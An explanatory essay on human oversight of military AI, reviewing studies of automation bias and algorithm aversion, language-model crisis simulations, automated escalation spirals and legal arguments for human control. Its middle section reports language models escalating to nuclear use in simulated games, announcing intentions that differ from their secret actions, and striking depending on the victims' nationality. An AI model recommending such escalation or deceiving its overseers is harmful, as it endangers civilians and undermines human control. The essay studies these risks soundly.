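If a machine is nearly always right, a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong day after day and gradually pays less attention. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2026 study of American cadets, cite a review of earlier experiments by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people missed significantly more of the machine's mistakes when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a program more accurate can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch its remaining errors.

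Checking also takes time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article about drones that accompany piloted fighters, describes a hypothetical pilot in combat who must choose from a list of targets rapidly produced by a drone's software. One of them is a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat, and the pilot might overlook the mistake in the rush. Even without time pressure, accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add another motive for accepting a machine's advice, which they call moral buffering. People who follow the advice can share the blame with the machine if the result is terrible, but they lose that option if they overrule it.

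Advice also affects what people look for. If software has labelled a blurred shape as a rocket launcher, an analyst tends to search for the parts of a launcher and explain away what doesn't fit. In their 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe an extreme case from the British Post Office, where officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people who ran local branches were thieves than that the accounting software was wrong. The faulty software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 of them.

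People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term algorithm aversion for the habit of relying on a human forecaster when a formula would do better, and noted that very little was known about when and why it occurs. One likely cause is that people forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a person's. An air-defence crew with this aversion could dismiss a correct missile warning.

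### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They first did five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback.

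Participants then completed ten test rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. After answering, they usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice would be right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

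Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most, because a little knowledge makes people overconfident. To test this, they combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and score on two factual questions into one index. People with the lowest scores on this index changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. People also changed their answers slightly more often in harder rounds and when the adviser was described as well tested.

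This curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. A person who changes 25 per cent of answers may be more gullible than one who changes 16 per cent, or more willing to accept a correction. The top of the index also represents few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was close to 0.9, and only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both factual questions correctly.

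Many participants were also bad at the task. The average score in the five practice rounds was 2.65, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested, so participants who switched to a wrong answer were often making a sensible decision. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect soldiers to do the task differently, but their next experiment gave a reason to expect that they would.

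### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They e-mailed all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the test. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

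The main results cover only the easier rounds with AI advice. In these rounds the picture still showed enough for people to work out the right answer themselves, so they could have caught wrong advice.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
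| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

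The adjusted estimates are about twice as high as the raw percentages because they come from a different set of trials. The 516 and 1,592 trials include those in which the AI was right, where nobody could follow wrong advice. Since the experimenters decided at random whether the advice would be right, about half of each total should have contained wrong advice. The rates for those trials alone are roughly

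cadets: 20 / 258 ≈ 7.8 per cent

public: 143 / 796 ≈ 18.0 per cent

The adjusted figures come from a regression on 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. The regression also controls for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, but these adjustments evidently change little. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. The adjusted figures are more useful than the raw ones for judging a safeguard, because they estimate how often people accept a wrong recommendation.

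The same reasoning casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If about 258 of the cadets' trials contained correct advice, the 229 supposed rejections would mean that cadets rejected it nearly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe of people who had scored 77 per cent in practice. More likely, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, would produce about 519 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. That is almost exactly the 516 counted. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent therefore cannot support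 their finding that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias.

The difference in following wrong advice is more robust, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets, who scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background and were more worried about AI's dangers. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as well tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice.

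However, in the regression, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. Practice scores did not either, so the cadets' greater skill does not obviously explain the difference. Their motivation, their familiarity with military aircraft or something else about them may explain it.

The comparison has other limits. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became widespread in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. The cadets all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and had a higher proportion of women. Cadets also have little experience of command. Matching the shape of a wing to a guide is much simpler than deciding whether a building is still a military base.

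The order of events may matter more than any of these. Participants had to give an answer before they saw the machine's advice, so the advice could not influence their first look at the picture. An officer who receives a list of recommended targets usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment may therefore underestimate automation bias in real reviews.

### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight black-and-white images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the symbol from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them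 that mistakes would kill children.

The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It agreed with them half of the time and disagreed the other half, at random and regardless of the right answer.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right. In the second experiment, the 423 online participants reversed their identification in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, worse than guessing. Participants changed their decisions on whether to fire about as often as they changed their identifications.

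The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. In the online experiment, people reversed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. People's opinion of the robot mattered more, and those who considered it intelligent were more likely to defer to it. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

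People gave some thought to when they deferred to the robot. Those who kept their answer had been about 66 per cent confident in it, compared with about 49 per cent for those who gave way. They were also more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than the reverse. But nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. Giving way when unsure would have been reasonable if the robot had really been an expert, but the danger is that people assumed it was one without evidence.

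Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. Their percentages cannot be compared directly with the cadets' either, because they counted only disagreements, while the adjusted estimates for cadets include trials in which a person's first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice. The difference is still large, and one plausible reason is that the cadets could check the picture against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. That explanation would fit the cases in Detroit and Minab, where reviewers without independent evidence added little protection.

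### Studies of soldiers and officer cadets

Research with Israeli soldiers produced nearly the opposite result. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments on a replica of a targeting program that the Israeli military uses. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 military personnel who took part showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

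Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program. More detailed information removed the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls this "a single study with clear limitations".

This study seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a program recommends, because it tested many people from an army that uses such programs. But soldiers could prefer an analyst's advice to a program's and still approve most of the program's mistakes. They might, to take invented figures, approve 80 per cent of an analyst's wrong recommendations and 70 per cent of a program's. It is also not clearly irrational to want more than a program's recommendation before a strike that could kill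 many civilians.

The study also does not refute +972 Magazine's account of 20-second checks in Gaza, because an experiment cannot easily reproduce weeks of work under pressure for more targets.

Extra information can also either help or harm people's judgment. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, and in a controlled study by National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate with an AI that explained its recommendations better. Even so, people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. An explanation that leads people to approve more recommendations is therefore an improvement only if they still reject the wrong ones.

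Dobos and other Australian researchers found that AI advice made no detectable difference, for better or worse, to whether trainee officers fired when they should. They showed 81 trainees short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Each trainee played a gunner with a remote weapon and could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some films, the advice appeared as labels like those of image-recognition software, which correctly or incorrectly identified objects such as a rifle or a camera. The researchers think the trainees trusted their own eyes.

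That explanation is convincing for a film in which a person can see the gun, but it would not apply to a program that bases its conclusions on thousands of telephone records. A difference of a few percentage points could also easily have gone undetected, because the 81 trainees made only 972 decisions, or about 324 for each type of label (correct, incorrect or missing) if the design divided them evenly.

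Working with a machine for longer does not seem to make people immune to its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, in which four million people would die, all of them civilians. About 48 per cent of cadets changed their choice, and the rate was almost the same for both advisers.

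When the adviser then recommended sparing civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their minds did so again. The dilemma had no right answer, so these changes were not errors, and without a group that received no advice, it is hard to tell how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. But the result is a reason for caution in proportionality reviews, in which an officer weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage. A recommendation may influence that judgement even when every fact in it is correct.

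There is less evidence on more senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey examined what made them say they would trust such a system, but people's stated trust can differ from what they do when they receive a recommendation.

### What a reviewer changes

Automation bias and algorithm aversion affect the value of human review in different ways, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a program recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. Without review, the military attacks all 1,000. A reviewer who catches 60 of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 90 of the correct ones changes the result as follows:

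| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes | 100 | 40 |
| Missed targets | 0 | 90 |
| Total errors | 100 | 130 |

The 40 remaining wrongful strikes result from automation bias or from errors that nobody could have spotted, and the 90 missed targets result from algorithm aversion or excessive caution. Review prevents 60 wrongful strikes but lowers the share of correct decisions from 90 to 87 per cent. An evaluator who counted only total errors would therefore recommend removing the reviewer.

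That would be right only if both kinds of error were equally bad. Let w be the number of missed targets that are as bad as one wrongful strike. Review prevents 60 wrongful strikes at the price of 90 missed targets, so it pays if 60w > 90, which means w > 1.5. More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and r the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. Review then pays if

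w > r(1 − e) / (c·e)

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and treats a rejected target as lost, although staff could examine it again. It also makes review harder to justify when the program is more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 6 of them and reject 99 correct ones, so a wrongful strike would have to count for more than 16.5 missed targets for review to be worthwhile. The better program would also cause 10 wrongful strikes without review, fewer than the 40 the worse program would cause with review.

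Adding reviewers brings smaller gains. Suppose a second person, equally skilled and with independent evidence, checks the 850 targets the first reviewer approved. This person would catch 24 of the remaining 40 wrong targets but also reject 81 of the 810 correct ones. The second check is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is worse than about 3.4 missed targets. If both reviewers relied on the same evidence, the gain would probably be smaller still, because the remaining wrong targets would be those that looked right on that evidence.

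## Crisis simulations run with language models

Language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Researchers have tested these models as leaders or advisers in simulated international crises. Nobody knows the correct move in such a crisis, so the researchers measure how far and how often the models escalate. In the experiments on reviewers, by contrast, researchers knew which advice was wrong because they had planted the errors.

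A typical simulation starts with a written description of a crisis. The researchers tell one model that it leads a country or advises its leader, and often assign the rival country to a second model. Each model picks an action from a list that may range from surrender to nuclear war, or describes its move in its own words. In longer games, software works out the consequences and adds them to the text each model receives next. The researchers score the actions by severity. Models generate text partly at random, so the same crisis can end differently each time it is run.

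### The early studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations for 14 turns. They tested five models, including Meta's Llama 2 and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. All five escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some started arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear attacks. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show whether human leaders would have been more careful.

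In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national-security experts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, but how aggressive they were depended on the instructions, such as whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's decision. The simulated players hardly responded to one another, and the models could not reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

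Companies have since replaced all of these models several times, so the two studies are poor evidence of how current models behave. They are still useful as a warning about instructions.

### Payne's nuclear games

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

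On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on cities, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the rival's cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest option chosen was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

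The 95 per cent figure may overstate nuclear use, because Payne counted every action valued at 450 or more as use, including two, at 850 and 950, that are only threats. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the number of games with actual use would fall to 17, or 81 per cent, which is still very high.

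Moves at 450 or above also seem more common when counted as a share of games than as a share of decisions. With two players, 329 turns contain 658 decisions. Payne counted 28 such moves before a game's final turn, about 5 per cent of the decisions made before final turns. Even if both sides had also made such a move in the final turn of every game, the share of all decisions would be only about 11 per cent.

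All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the game replaced with all-out war. Payne had programmed such accidents to imitate the confusion of war, giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of causing one. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games, a figure that mostly reflects the probabilities Payne set. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs wrongly presents it as the share of games in which models exceeded their own reasoning.

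### Deadlines and the rules of the game

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated far more in these games. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances (its game against itself counts as two) and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. The average severity of its actions rose from 78 to 200, while the other two models' averages barely changed.

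Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. In one of the deadline scenarios, the model was told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first of these scenarios in earlier rounds that had no enforced deadline. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds. A cleaner test would run each scenario many times with and without a deadline and change nothing else.

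The scoring also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession while its rival attacked therefore lost ground, and nothing in the rules offset that loss, such as credit for lives saved or a negotiated peace. Threats of a strategic strike also moved less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models saw the results of each turn but not the underlying numbers, so their avoidance of concessions is unsurprising. A person who wanted to win might have done the same, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

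### Contrary results

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results from their own game but did not get them. Their models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. The models launched nuclear weapons only in the third version, after League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

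They conclude that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than a model's disposition, but present this as a hypothesis because they ran each version only a few times. They also do not know which of two differences from Payne's game mattered, the freedom to set goals or the lack of a menu.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight American and Chinese models for single decisions in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten it in between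 8 and 22 per cent.

This conflicts less with Payne's results than it seems to, because his games gave the models many chances to escalate. An average game contained about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

A system that looks very restrained in single answers could therefore still be dangerous if people consulted it repeatedly during a long crisis.

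A study of language found the opposite extreme. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asked models in several languages whether to launch, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), three Claude models launched in 52 runs in English but only 5 of 180 in Japanese when their side was equal or stronger. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2, which three of these studies tested, shows how much depends on the design:

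| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Win a long game | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Win before time runs out | 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Decide whether to launch | 93–100% of runs |

The rows use different units, and Payne's include some actions that were only threats, but these differences cannot explain why the results range from almost never to almost always.

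### Imitation, objectives and advice

Models may escalate for several reasons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the training text, which contains a lot about deterrence and coercion and relatively little about how crises end peacefully. Thrillers and films about nuclear war may add to this imbalance, since a crisis that ends quietly makes a less dramatic story. A model given a scenario with names like "State Alpha" and "Premier Beta" may also continue it in the style of texts that use such names.

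Jensen and colleagues found some evidence that models imitate what people have written about each country. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. In a small sample of written explanations, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The difference between countries does not prove bias, because countries do have different doctrines and it may be sensible for the advice to reflect them.

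The models may draw their moves from the training text and choose among them partly because of the objective and the scoring. The results still matter, because a real government would also give a model objectives, and its staff would also write prompts that describe a threat in alarming terms. But the percentages cannot be used to estimate how a military system would behave. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, and no outsider has tested one.

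No state is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions. A more realistic concern is that officials will rely on a model's advice. Tong Zhao, a nuclear-policy specialist at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, thinks that extremely short timelines would give planners stronger reasons to rely on AI. Rivera and colleagues warned that people might carry out a model's proposals with minimal deliberation, which would in practice leave the decisions to the model. The simulations do not test this because no person in them receives the advice and decides whether to follow it.

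A language model can give an officer different answers to the same question. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one answer, with a confident explanation, and would not know that asking again might have produced another. Asking 20 times would expose the disagreement and take a computer little time, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about it.

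Wording had a smaller effect in this benchmark than in the games. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2. They had no significant effect on five of the eight models.

Newer models may behave differently. In an informal test, Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so one model's results may not hold for another, even one from the same company and generation.

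### Escalation at machine speed

A separate fear is that two opposing automated systems, even simple ones with fixed rules, could escalate a crisis. Suppose one country's system detects unusual activity and moves its air defences to a higher alert. The rival's system detects the alert, treats it as preparation for an attack and responds. Each system then treats the other's latest response as a new warning, and the exchange may go through many rounds before a person understands what started it.

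Whether an exchange between automated systems spirals depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response is k times as strong as the move that provoked it, the nth response is kⁿ times as strong as the original move. Suppose that the systems respond every ten seconds and that people need five minutes to intervene, about as long as an officer took to order a ceasefire after the Gettysburg fired on American jets in 2024. That leaves time for 30 responses. If each is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the final one is about 17 times as strong as the first move (1.1³⁰). If each is 10 per cent weaker, the final one is about 4 per cent as strong. Speed therefore removes the time in which people could correct a rule that makes responses too strong, but it does not cause escalation by itself.

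No public account documents such a spiral between armed forces. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American research institute CSIS, uses wargames to study what the Cuban missile crisis would look like "at machine speed." But the players were people with at least ten years of national security experience, so the games examine how humans approach such a crisis, not how two automated systems would interact.

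### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems driving one another is the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour that afternoon. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction that September.

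According to the regulators, an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume without adding real buyers, which caused the selling program to sell faster. Nobody had intended this result, which came from each program following its own rules.

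An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Individual shares kept falling for a time, and a few briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

The crash shows that programs can amplify one another faster than people can understand what is happening. But markets have safeguards that war lacks. The traders used a common exchange that could stop them all at once, whereas two hostile states have no common authority, and each would fear that the other might ignore a pause. The exchanges could also cancel trades after they were made, which is impossible with a missile strike.

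Other differences make a military spiral less likely. Trading programs receive one another's orders almost instantly and can trade thousands of times a minute. Military systems, by contrast, observe each other through imperfect sensors, aircraft and ships take time to move, and a battery eventually runs out of missiles. Many traders also switched off their programs during the crash, which left fewer buyers and made prices fall further. An air-defence battery that switches off instead removes one source of escalation, at the risk of leaving its side exposed.

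Even with nearly complete trading records, the cause remained in dispute. The futures exchange objected that the large sale was only a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. The cause of a military spiral would be harder to establish, because investigators would have to combine secret records from two enemies.

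## The arguments for and against requiring human control

In 2010, an automatic five-second pause steadied the futures market in Chicago, following a rule that people had written in advance. Armed forces can control weapons in the same way, so a demand for human control can mean either that people must set the rules beforehand or that a person must make each decision as it arises.

One form of human control is approval, in which a person confirms each attack before it happens, as a Patriot operator does in semi-automatic mode. In the other, a commander limits where, for how long and against what a weapon may act, and the weapon selects its own targets within those limits. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, recommends such limits for every autonomous weapon it would not ban outright. They cover the type of target, the duration, area and scale of the operation, and the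 situations in which the weapon may be used, such as only where there are no civilians. The ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in time.

A simple formula shows how limits reduce errors:

expected false targets = f × d × A × T

Here f is the false-alarm rate, d the number of harmless objects that appear per square kilometre per hour, A the area and T the time. Suppose a weapon mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If it searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, and five civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour, it will select about ten of them. If it searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the figure falls to 0.25. For the same smaller search in a desert with a hundredth of the traffic, it falls to 0.0025. Requiring human approval does not change the number of false alarms, but relies on a person to catch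 them before the attack.

### Context that a system was not built for

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) describes situations that would confuse a machine. A man with a rifle may not be a fighter, since in some regions carrying a weapon is a matter of male honour. Old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. A badly wounded soldier lying apart from his comrades is not a lawful target, but a sensor may be unable to tell him from one lying in ambush. People can often recognise such cases because they know how other people behave.

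Sparrow also gives the best reply. Submarines, fighter aircraft and air-defence radars look or sound very different from civilian objects and operate where there are few of them. He thinks a machine might even be more reliable than a person in a small area with such targets. Surrender remains a problem, however, because a warship that has lost its guns and is barely afloat may look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

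Sparrow doubted in 2016 that any computer without human-level intelligence could make these judgements. Software has since become much better at recognising objects, which weakens this part of his case. However, good results on test images do not show how a program will perform against an enemy who hides.

The argument also depends on the person knowing the context. Reviewers who saw only the database entry for the Minab school had less information than anyone looking at a recent satellite image. The analysts who watched a driver in Kabul for eight hours had plenty of context but misread it. The argument therefore supports approval by someone who has information the machine lacks, but gives little support to approval by someone who sees only the machine's output.

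### What the law of war requires

Three rules matter most. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians.

Proportionality is probably the hardest of these to automate, because no sensor can measure how much a target matters. Sparrow points out that a target's importance depends on what the attack is meant to achieve, whether the army has another way to achieve it, and whether it will get another chance. Destroying a bridge may justify some risk to civilians when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but none a week later. A program can estimate how many people are near the bridge, but an officer who knows the wider plan has to judge the value of destroying it.

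The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) presents context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement. Autonomous weapons make these assessments difficult because, as the ICRC explains, they strike when sensor data match a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target or know what it will be.

The reply is that a commander can make the assessment before launch. If every enemy warship in a stretch of open sea is worth sinking and no civilian ship is near, one judgement can cover several attacks. This seems right, but the judgement no longer holds if a ferry enters the area or the enemy surrenders. The law therefore does not obviously require approval of each attack, but it does require an assessment that stays valid until the last shot, which is why limits on area and duration matter.

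The duty to verify also affects programs that only recommend targets. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele, an international law researcher at LMU Munich, argues that having a person present is not enough to fulfil this duty. If software filtered the intelligence, the commander must also assess how reliable the software and its data are. How much verification is feasible depends on the time and means available, but since journalists identified the school from public sources, she doubts the military was unable to do the same. This is her interpretation of the law, not a court ruling.

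### Who answers for a death

Human Rights Watch and its partners warn that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for unlawful killings. Sparrow is concerned with weapons so complex that nobody can be sure what they will attack, even when they work perfectly. If such a weapon killed someone unlawfully, the commander could truthfully say that he did not choose the victim, and the programmer that she could not have foreseen the attack. Since war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, it might be impossible to convict either of them.

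In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that a machine is not a moral agent, so a human must always bear responsibility. He mentions scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers. With so many candidates, each can blame another, a problem the ICRC calls the "diffusion of moral responsibility".

A state could solve part of this problem by holding the commander who sets a weapon's limits accountable for everything it does within them. That would be fair only if the commander could predict how the weapon would behave. The ICRC (2026) would therefore prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

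Approval does not guarantee accountability either. People approved the launch against the Tornado and the drone strike in Kabul, and investigators found no negligence in the first case and no violation of the law in the second. A named approver gives investigators somebody to question, but that person may not be the one most at fault.

### Whether a machine should decide to kill a person

The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement objected that autonomous weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with "sensors, software and machine processes" (RCRC Conference, 2022). Unlike the other arguments for human control, this objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

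Sparrow develops it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat one another as persons even in war. A soldier who holds fire because he sees a civilian recognises her right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, nobody recognises the victim as a person in this way, and in a sense nobody decided that this particular person should die.

Sparrow admits that treating the robot as the killer is a weakness in the argument. One could equally regard the robot as a tool that a commander uses to kill somebody he cannot identify, as an artillery officer does when shelling a trench. Whether such a killing is disrespectful would then depend largely on what people conventionally take it to express. Sparrow still thinks the argument is strong enough to justify a ban.

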